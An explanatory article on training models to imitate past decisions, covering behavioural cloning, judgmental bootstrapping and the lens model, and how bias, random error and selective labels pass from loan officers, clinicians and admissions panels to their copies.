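# What AI systems inherit when they are trained to imitate existing decision procedures

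## What it means to train a system on past decisions

Many AI systems learn to make decisions from records of decisions that a person, a rule or another model made earlier. A bank, for example, may have twenty years of loan files, each recording the facts of an application and whether it was approved or refused. A model trained on those files can give a new application the answer that the bank's loan officers would probably have given. Training a model on examples of what a decision maker did in given situations is called *imitation learning*. The *legacy procedure*, or *source*, is the person, rule or older model that supplied the examples, and the *copy* is the model trained to reproduce its decisions.

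A copy of a decision procedure can agree with the original in almost every case and still be a poor replacement. It may repeat the original's mistakes, lose something the original did well that no one had noticed, or make mistakes the original never made. Distinguishing these failures takes some vocabulary and a little mathematics.

### What organisations copy, and why

A written rule is the easiest source to picture. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up the geometry of an encounter, such as distance, angles and speeds, in a very large table and returns one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed every entry in advance. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to reproduce the table's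 scores.

The usual example of a human operator is a driver. Engineers log the car's camera images and the driver's steering, and a model learns to predict the steering from the images. The textbook recipe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) starts with collecting such logs.

The source can also be an older model. In a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a system called VPT, which began with a model trained on labelled recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. That model then worked out the players' actions in a much larger body of video, and its answers became the training data for a model that imitates play. (Where a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs, the usual word is distillation.)

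One reason to train a system to copy an existing decision procedure is that the copy can run faster. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) describes a good power-wrench controller that chose the motor's torque by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The wrench needs a new command every millisecond, but the controller took 115.9 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor. A neural network trained on 1.5 million of its solutions took 0.24 milliseconds. The network's run time is also constant, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists both speed and constant run time as core motives for copying controllers of this type.

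Cost is another reason to imitate an existing procedure. The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The network that imitates the table takes up 2.4 megabytes. The saving is more obvious when a system imitates human operators, because the organisation pays for their time.

The last reason to copy past decisions is that often nobody can say exactly what the decision maker is trying to achieve. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses driving as its example. A precise formula for good driving is hard to write, and experimenting on the road is a bad idea, but watching expert drivers is usually feasible. Copying is sensible in such cases, but if no one has written down the objective, no one can score the copy against it, and the only available measure is how closely the copy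 agrees with the source.

### What the training rewards

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, the supervised prediction of the decision from the recorded situation. Write $s_i$ for the situation in record $i$, $a_i$ for the action that the source took there, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the average log-probability of the recorded actions:

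$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss on each record is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Suppose the bank has 100 files that are identical in every recorded fact, and its officers approved 70 of them. If the model approves such files with probability $q$, its average score on them is $0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log(1-q)$. The slope of that expression is $0.7/q - 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.7$, so the model scores highest when it matches the officers' approval rate.

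The same holds for any number of actions. If $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of the time that the source chose $a$ in situation $s$, then

$$\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s) = -H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $H(p)$, the entropy of the source's choices, does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures mismatch. It is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $p$. So the best solution is $\pi^*(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)$, the source's own action frequencies in each situation. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) states this result for unlimited data. For a finite set of records, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the solution as the number of times the source took the action in that situation,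 divided by the number of times the situation occurred. If a situation never occurred, the paper assigns equal probability to every action, because the model's choices there do not affect the loss.

None of this depends on repayment. If all 30 refusals were mistakes, the ideal copy would still refuse 30 per cent of such applicants. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) considers a person who, while teaching a robot, sometimes moves right when the object is on the left; the standard objective treats those moves as something to match, like all the others. More data does not correct such mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that if the source's policy is among the $|\Pi|$ policies the model can represent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of mismatch) between the copy's behaviour and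 the source's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is now the number of recorded runs. Ten times as many runs cut this bound to a tenth, however good or bad the source is.

The formula depends on two conditions. First, $s$ must be read as the situation *as recorded*. Yu points out that if the decision maker used private information, the learner sees only the frequencies in the records, and reproducing them may not reproduce the original behaviour. Second, the model must be able to express those frequencies. Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, give the standard counterexample. Some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and some on the right, and a model trained with squared error on the steering angle predicts the average, which is straight ahead.

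Past decisions can also influence a model that was not trained on them. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, along with a written policy and three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. With an instruction to ignore the recorded decisions, the effect was still 29 points. The team detected no such effect in Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models tested. All the requests were close calls, so the results may not apply to clear-cut ones. Still, an organisation that includes old cases in a prompt may be reproducing its past decisions even if it never trained a model on them.

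### Three targets in one loan file

So far the model has predicted the decision. The same records usually contain other things it could predict, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose a borrower asks for a loan of 10,000 and the officer approves it. The borrower loses a job, misses two payments in the first year, finds other work and repays the whole sum in year five. The quantity a model learns to predict for each case is called a *label*, and this one file could provide three different labels.

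| Training target | Label in this file | Which files have such a label |
|---|---|---|
| Past decision | Approved | All of them |
| Proxy label | In arrears within twelve months | Approved loans at least a year old |
| Outcome | Repaid in full | Approved loans that have run their course |

The *outcome* is what happened after the decision. A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome, here because a lender does not want to wait five years to learn the outcome. In this file, the proxy counts against the borrower despite an outcome in the borrower's favour.

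A model is strictly a copy of a decision procedure only if it is trained to reproduce that procedure's past decisions. A British medical school did this in the 1980s, when it built an admissions program from its own earlier selections.

Whether a measure is a proxy or the outcome itself depends on what one wants to know. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, treat loan default as a proxy for "creditworthiness", which nobody ever observes. That seems right if the lender wants to know how reliable the applicant is in general, but too strict if the lender wants to know whether this loan was repaid. Often the right target is not obvious, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) stresses that the choice can change which individuals a model selects. Employers also have to choose a target. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic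 decision-making*, asks whether a "good" employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late, and notes that judging staff by punctuality may disadvantage poorer employees with long journeys to work.

A model trained on outcomes still depends on the legacy procedure, because past decisions determine which outcomes are available to learn from. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) points out that a refused loan applicant never gets the chance to repay. Such data have *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome is known only for cases that the legacy procedure decided one way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail records, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

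### What a source can contain

Four properties of a legacy procedure need names.

*Random error* is variation in decisions on cases that are alike in every relevant way. For example, an officer might approve a loan application on Monday and refuse an equivalent one on Friday. *Bias* is error that recurs in the same direction for the same kind of case, as when officers keep refusing self-employed applicants who would have repaid as reliably as anyone else.

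A *blind spot* is a kind of case whose outcome the procedure never observed, or to which it never responded. For example, a bank that has never lent to anyone without a credit history doesn't know how such people repay. An *unstated safety margin* is the distance a procedure keeps from a dangerous limit without recording the limit or the reason. For example, a boiler operator holds the temperature at 160 degrees because something fails at 180, but the log records only the 160.

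### Inherited, lost or introduced

To find out what copying did, put the source and the copy side by side on the same cases. A flaw that appears in both is *inherited*. A virtue that appears only in the source is *lost*. A fault that appears only in the copy is one that copying *introduced*. (Copying can also remove a flaw. Julian and colleagues report that their network smoothed out artefacts of the table's coarse grid and did better than the table on most of their simulated measures.)

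The collision-avoidance networks clearly show a fault introduced in training, because the table gives a definite right answer for every state. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used networks with the tables they imitate. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states marked "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those where the table prescribes a turn. An overall average hides this gap because clear states take up so much of the table.

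The five networks were picked arbitrarily from a set of 45, so the exact range may not hold for the rest. The size of the gap also depends on the loss function used in training. Julian and colleagues found that ordinary squared error preserved 72 to 74 per cent of the turning advice, while a loss that penalised confusing the best advice with the others preserved 90 to 94 per cent. Still, all five networks had the weakness in the same place, where a mistake could cause a collision.

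When a network imitates a written rule, developers can correct its errors by consulting the original. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that divides the possible encounters into boxes, checks each box for disagreement between the network and the table, and uses the table for the boxes that fail. Each ACAS Xu table covers nearly 90 million states, and nobody could question a driver about that many situations, so a network trained on a driver's decisions can't be checked this way.

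Training a system to copy drivers introduces a further fault, because each action affects the situations that follow. A small steering error puts the car somewhere the human never went. The records contain no examples from there, so the next error is likely to be larger. Gao and colleagues conclude that low imitation error does not guarantee success in a *closed-loop test*, one in which the model's actions change the situations it meets next. In the standard worst-case analysis, which Liu summarises, an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, so a journey ten times as long can accumulate a hundred times as much error.

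Strengths that a copy loses are harder to spot, because one has to notice what is missing. At each step, the wrench controller solves a problem that includes the tool's physical limits. Its copy was trained only on examples of commands that took those limits into account. Benazet and colleagues therefore ran 35,000 simulated trajectories, and in 97.99 per cent of them the copy stayed within 2 per cent of the controller's output throughout. In their simulated comparison, the copy also kept the hammer within its limit, as the controller did. But the copy does not explicitly calculate with the limits, so statistical testing has to take the place of that calculation.

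### Two hard cases

Suppose a bank adopted a rule to refuse applicants who earn less than 20,000 a year. The rule was right at the time, but inflation has since made the threshold far too low. If the bank still applies the rule, a system trained on its decisions inherits the flaw, and both are too lenient. If the bank raised the threshold to 30,000 last year but trained the system on older files, the system is too lenient but the bank is not, so copying introduced the fault.

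Suppose the copy is trained on equal numbers of files from both periods, with the dates left out. The old threshold approved all applicants who earn 25,000, and the new one refused them all, so the copy that minimizes the loss approves them with probability one half, a policy that nobody at the bank ever followed. The classification works here only if we compare the source and the copy on today's cases and specify which version of the source we mean.

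A cautious habit that is wasteful in most cases but vital in a few is also hard to classify as a flaw or a virtue. Suppose a loan officer telephones the employer of every applicant for a large loan, at a cost of 10 in staff time per call. In 999 calls out of 1,000, the employer confirms what the form says. The remaining call exposes a forged payslip and saves the bank 50,000.

A faithful copy will keep ordering the call, since the call is in every record. The danger is that someone who reviews the copy later will remove the call to make it faster. A reviewer who examines 500 past files has about a 61 per cent chance of finding no forgery, and will then see the call as pure waste. The call is unnecessary in 999 of every 1,000 files, but the loss it prevents in the remaining one is five times the money wasted on the others. An account of what the copy has inherited or lost therefore has to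 treat each kind of case separately, with a cost for each, rather than judge the habit as a whole.

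## Random error and when a copy outperforms its source

Suppose a bank's officers approved 70 per cent of a group of identical applicants, all of whom would repay. The ideal behavioural clone gives approval a probability of 70 per cent for each applicant. If the bank draws each decision at random with that probability, the copy is as erratic as the officers and is right about 70 per cent of the time, as they were. If the bank always takes the more likely answer, the copy approves the whole group and is right every time, even though it was trained only on the officers' decisions.

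Management researchers and psychologists were already studying this effect in the 1960s. They fitted a regression equation, here a weighted sum of the recorded facts, to a person's past judgments, then compared its accuracy with the person's. An equation fitted to hundreds of judgments averages over the person's good and bad days, so most of the random error cancels out. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes with naming the method "bootstrapping", because the forecasters seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. The longer name, *judgmental bootstrapping*, distinguishes it from what statisticians call bootstrapping. This literature calls any decision maker a "judge".

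### Managers and clinicians

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied managers who set production and staffing levels. To improve their decisions, he took the coefficients of a decision rule from the managers' own past decisions, rather than following the usual method of modeling the firm's costs and solving for the best plan. The theory, as Kunreuther (1969) put it in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, is that a manager's decisions are good on average but may vary a great deal around that average.

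According to Armstrong, Bowman's rules would have improved on the managers' actual decisions in three of the four companies studied, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. Kunreuther's rule for an electronics firm would have cut inventory by 25 per cent while improving service. The rule helped when the manager had little information about future sales. That fits the theory, since a manager who knows a large order is coming has good reason to depart from habit.

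*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports a test on clinicians that is often cited in later work. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted one equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, and then checked both the clinicians and their equations against those diagnoses.

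The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's correlated 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86 per cent of the equations doing better than the clinician they came from. When Goldberg built the equations on 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, 79 per cent still did better. When he built them on only 86 patients, 72 per cent did.

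An equation fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, so there is little reason to copy clinicians where good outcome data exist. Goldberg had in mind settings where such data are scarce, like a suicide prevention centre whose psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller.

In one case, however, the source outperformed its copy. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for an equation fitted to that average. The average also did better than the typical clinician or the typical equation.

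### The lens model equation

A short piece of algebra explains both results. Fit two regressions on the same recorded facts, one predicting the outcome and one predicting the judge's decision. Scale everything to have mean zero and variance one. The outcome $y_e$ and the judgment $y_s$ then each split into a predicted part and a leftover part:

$$y_e = R_e\,\hat y_e + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;u_e \qquad\qquad y_s = R_s\,\hat y_s + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\;u_s$$

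Least squares leaves each leftover uncorrelated with every recorded fact, and so with both predictions. When one multiplies the two expressions and averages over cases, the cross terms vanish, and what remains is the *lens model equation*:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judge's decisions and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the recorded facts. It measures how predictable the world is.
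- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's decisions and the best linear prediction of those decisions. The usual name is consistency, although a judge who follows a complicated policy without fail will also score low.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, $\hat y_e$ and $\hat y_s$. It measures how well the judge's policy matches the world once the inconsistency is gone.
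- $C$ is the correlation between the two leftovers, $u_e$ and $u_s$. It is positive when the judge departs from the linear policy for good reasons.

The model of the judge outputs only $\hat y_s$, so its correlation with the outcome is $G R_e$. This removes the factor $R_s$, which lowers the judge's correlation, but it also removes the second term.

Take $G = 0.9$, $R_e = R_s = 0.7$ and $C = 0$. The judge scores $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.44$ and the model $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. Now let $C$ rise. Each square root is about 0.714, so the judge's score becomes $0.44 + 0.51\,C$, which overtakes 0.63 once $C$ exceeds about 0.37. In general the judge wins when $C$ is larger than

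$$C^* = G\,\frac{R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

| Case | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $C$ | $C^*$ | Judge | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Goldberg's typical clinician | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of Goldberg's 29 clinicians | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

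Averaging the judgments of 29 clinicians had cancelled most of the random error, which is why $R_s$ is so high in the last row. The equation therefore had little noise to remove, and it still omitted what the clinicians knew beyond a weighted sum. Pooling several people's judgments and modelling one person's are partly substitutes, because both reduce random error. Pooling did better here, but it requires everyone to judge every case.

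$C$ can be positive for two reasons. A loan officer may combine recorded facts in a way that no weighted sum can express, for example by worrying about debt only when income is irregular. A more flexible model could learn that. Or the officer may know something that isn't in the file, which no model of the file can recover. Armstrong gives the example of a racehorse with a broken leg. The injury would stop anyone at the track from betting on the horse, but it wouldn't change the prediction of a model with no input for the horse's health.

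### How large the gain is

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of the judges. About four fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, though, and most of the judges were novices. The models' average gain over the judges was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field. It was 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts.

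Experts also had a much higher average $C$ than novices (0.17 against 0.03), so they seem to have known things that the linear models missed. A bank or hospital that copies its staff is mostly copying experts, so consistency alone seems a weak reason to expect the copy to outperform them. Even the small gains may be slightly overstated, because Karelaia and Hogarth computed them from the equation rather than by testing each model on new cases.

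Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which the judges got feedback as they went along, on the grounds that people at work rarely get it. That left 35 studies, 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models' average gain over the judges was 0.07 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), and they did better in 42 of the 52 tasks.

The average gain was 0.00 in medicine, 0.02 in business, 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology. The psychology figure depends almost entirely on one study, in which eight students predicted other people's attitude and examination scores and the models gained as much as 0.73. Without that study, the psychology average falls to about 0.02. The confidence intervals for all four fields include zero, so the ranking is weak evidence of real differences between the fields.

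Kaufmann and Wittmann then corrected the statistics for measurement error and similar distortions in the 44 tasks where this was possible. The average gain rose to 0.23. In medicine it rose from 0.01 to 0.35, and experts now seemed to benefit more than novices (0.22 against 0.17), the reverse of the uncorrected result. They consider the corrected figures more accurate. But these figures estimate what the correlations would be with cleaner measurement, and an organisation has to work with the records it has. Because the results change so much under correction, they are also a weak basis for saying who gains most.

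### Whether the judge's weights matter

The standard explanation for these gains was that people follow good principles badly and the model extracts the principles. Dawes gave this explanation in a 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. Dawes (1972) quoted it and added "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

Nobody had checked whether the weights needed to come from the judge at all. Dawes had a research assistant draw the weights at random, keeping only their direction, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each data set. Dawes also tried giving every input the same weight. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), set out the results for five tasks, as correlations with the true outcome:

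| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
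| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

As before, every model of the judges did better than the judges themselves. But random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks and about equally well in a fourth. The judges' weights were clearly better than random ones only in the ellipse task, where people had trained for days and were given the right answer after each trial. Equal weights did better than the judges' weights in all five tasks.

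The fourth row is the weakest evidence in the table. It comes from the admissions study, which covered 111 students but had usable committee ratings for only 23. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56.

Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some way from the best ones give nearly the same answers. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated inputs, the scores $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. Almost any sensible weights, including the judge's, will therefore do nearly as well as the best ones.

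On this view, people contribute by choosing which features to look at and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did.

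How the inputs are coded can even decide whether the copy wins. In a study of 43 bank loan officers, who had to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, the officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms and the models of them about 72 per cent. Some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, the share of models that beat their officer went from 23 to 72 per cent. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right about 80 per cent of the firms.)

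A copy that outperforms its source is therefore only weak evidence that it has captured the source's expertise. An easy check is to compare the copy with an equal-weights model on the same inputs. The results described here come from weighted sums of at most 11 inputs. A large neural network can learn more of a judge's valid but complicated habits, and also more of the invalid habits that a weighted sum would leave out. Strong models can sometimes outperform weaker AI teachers too, but the old experiments don't show why.

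### Bias survives, and consistency can make it worse

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that point the same way. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. In the lens model equation, such mistakes lower $G$, which the judge and the model have in common.

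A copy can also do more harm than its source. Suppose the officers in the opening example instead refuse 70 per cent of a group of self-employed applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The other 30 per cent get loans only because the officers are inconsistent, and a copy that always takes the more likely answer refuses them too. In any group of identical cases with one right answer, a copy that follows the majority is always right if its source is right more than half the time, and always wrong if its source is right less than half the time.

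Armstrong reviewed 11 comparisons between bootstrapping models and the people they imitated. The models were more accurate in eight, tied in two and less accurate in one. In that one, interviewers for the Israeli military rated conscripts' chances of success, and the researchers checked the ratings against later disciplinary offences. The correlation was 0.230 for the interviewers and 0.216 for their models. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, and Armstrong sees no reason why independence should predict good discipline, so the models may have done worse because they applied a wrong rule more consistently. Armstrong makes a similar point about academic reviewers. They tend to be biased against surprising findings, so researchers who have such findings should hope that their reviewers are unreliable.

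Most of the evidence in this literature consists of correlations, which cannot detect a consistent bias such as a judge marking every case ten points too harshly. Goldberg counted this as an advantage, because clinicians with different ideas about how common psychosis is could still be compared fairly. For a lender it is a serious gap, because a model of an officer who is too strict with everyone could achieve a higher correlation than the officer and still turn away thousands of good customers.

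### Following the most common treatment

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to medicine in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They trained decision trees to predict which treatment clinicians would choose. A decision tree uses a series of questions about patients' records to sort them into groups, in this case groups that clinicians tended to treat alike. The proposed policy gives each patient the most common treatment in their group. Because the records come from many clinicians, this amounts to doing what most of them would do.

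The most-common-treatment policy had a higher estimated score than current practice in two sets of patient records. The first covered 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and eight types of treatment, with a score that rises as disease activity falls. The policy scored 0.7 and current practice −1.1, a difference of 1.8 points on the disease activity index. The second covered 11,482 patients with sepsis, with each survivor scored as +100 and each death as −100. The policy scored 74.1 and current practice 71.6, which corresponds to a rise in survival from 85.8 to about 87.1 per cent. Over 50 random splits of the sepsis data, the middle half of the policy's estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, so that improvement could easily be noise.

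No patient was treated under the policy, so the estimates come from past patients who happened to receive what it would have recommended. Patients who were less likely to receive that treatment count for more. The sepsis estimate is based on the equivalent of about 64 equally weighted patients, out of 2,297 in the test set, and the arthritis estimate on the equivalent of 406 out of 779.

These numbers are respectable compared with those for policies that reinforcement learning had optimised for better outcomes. Those policies differed so much from what clinicians did that their estimates rested on the equivalent of between 2 and 19 patients. A policy of choosing treatments at random got the highest sepsis score, 97.9, but that estimate rested on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. Staying close to current practice makes a policy much easier to evaluate, although, as Matsson and colleagues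 say, it does not guarantee an improvement.

The evaluation also assumes no *unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. If so, differences in treatment within a narrowly enough defined group of patients are only variation between clinicians, and standardising treatment within that group is reasonable. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that they had only the recorded variables and that the assumption may fail.

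Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Eighty receive the standard drug, and 20 receive an alternative because their doctors noticed signs of liver trouble that nobody entered in the database. The policy would give all 100 the standard drug and harm the 20. The evaluation would not reveal this harm, because it would count each of the 80 who did well on the standard drug as 1.25 patients and treat their results as the expected results for the whole group.

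## Bias and the choice of what the model predicts

St George's Hospital Medical School in London built an admissions program from its own earlier selections. The school received roughly 2,000 applications a year and rejected about three quarters of them without an interview. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how he and the other assessors made this first cut and wrote a program to do it. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would also be more consistent.

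Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the case in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal. Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

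In late 1986 two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that the commission found a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and being a woman added 3 on average. Lower scores were better. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes asking an administrator to enter the same applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a woman who was not white, a difference equal to the two penalties combined. The man would have got an interview and the woman a rejection.

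The commission found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced the selectors' bias. They are probably right about where the penalties came from, since Franglen derived them from past selections. But the program's match with the panel doesn't show that the penalties were the same size as the panel's own. IEEE Spectrum treats the 90 to 95 per cent as the share of applicants on whom the program and the panel agreed. If so, they disagreed on 100 to 200 applicants a year, which leaves room for the program to have been noticeably harsher or milder than the panel towards the 60. If the panel was marking down non-European names, the penalties also improved the match, because a program that ignored names would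 have agreed with the panel less often.

Human selectors elsewhere seem to have responded to names too. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other factors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74), and a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. St George's had a better record than most London schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. However, investigators could read the penalties St George's applied because the school had written them into a program.

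### When bias is inherited and when it reverses

The common saying "bias in, bias out" fits St George's, where the program predicted the panel's decisions. Suppose the program had instead predicted which students would pass their exams, using the records of students the panel had admitted. If the panel demanded more of applicants with non-European names, the ones who got in would be unusually strong. The program might then have rated such applicants above others with the same grades.

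Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, turn this idea into a set of theorems. Their main example is police searches, but they show that the argument carries over to lending, hiring and college admissions. In the lending version, a loan officer sees the recorded facts $X$, the applicant's group $R$ (1 for the group the officer is biased against, 0 for the other) and some useful information $U$ that never reaches the file, such as an impression from an interview. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. The officer correctly estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, $p = E[Y \mid X, U, R]$, and approves the loan when

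$$p \ge c + \tau R$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary threshold and $\tau > 0$ is the extra margin the officer demands of the disfavoured group. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*, because the officer judges the applicants' chances correctly but acts as if lending to one group were less attractive.

Write $m$ for the average repayment probability of everyone with a given record and group, and $V = p - m$ for the amount by which the unrecorded information moves the officer's estimate. The bank sees repayment only for approved applicants ($S = 1$), so a model trained on those outcomes learns

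$$E[Y \mid X, R, S=1] = m + E[\,V \mid V \ge c + \tau R - m\,]$$

A larger $\tau$ cuts off the lowest values of $V$ in the disfavoured group, so the average of the remaining values rises or stays the same. In the other group $R = 0$, so $\tau$ has no effect. The more biased the officer is, the more favourably the model rates the disfavoured group. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

A model trained on the officer's decisions, by contrast, learns the share of applicants approved. This share falls as $\tau$ rises, so the model inherits the bias.

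The bank could also keep everyone in the data and count each refused applicant as a default. The label is then $Y \times S$, which is 1 only for people who got a loan and repaid it. Raising $\tau$ removes some of those people and adds none, so this model inherits the bias as well. Rambachan and Roth note that this label is common in some medical applications. (Lenders also have less crude ways of filling in the missing outcomes.)

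### A worked example

Suppose a loan officer reviews two groups of 100 applicants whose files are identical apart from the group. In each group, 50 people have a 0.9 probability of repaying and 50 have a 0.6 probability. The officer can tell which are which at interview, but not from the files. The officer approves everyone in group A but requires a probability above 0.8 in group B, and so approves only the 50 people there with a probability of 0.9.

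All 100 people in group A get loans, and on average 75 repay. In group B, 50 get loans and 45 repay.

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, approved applicants only | 75/100 = 0.75 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| The officer's decision | 100/100 = 1.00 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Repayment, with refusals counted as defaults | 75/100 = 0.75 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| True repayment rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |

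If the bank lends to anyone with a predicted repayment rate above 0.8, the outcome model approves all of group B and none of group A. This favours group B but is a mistake, because the bank expects 90 of those 100 borrowers to repay and only 75 will. Rambachan and Roth also distinguish favourable predictions from accurate ones. In their analysis, as the officer becomes more biased, the model's predictions for the disfavoured group become more favourable and less accurate.

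A model trained with refusals counted as defaults can refuse more of group B than the officer did. With a cut-off of 0.7, it approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, half of whom the officer would have approved.

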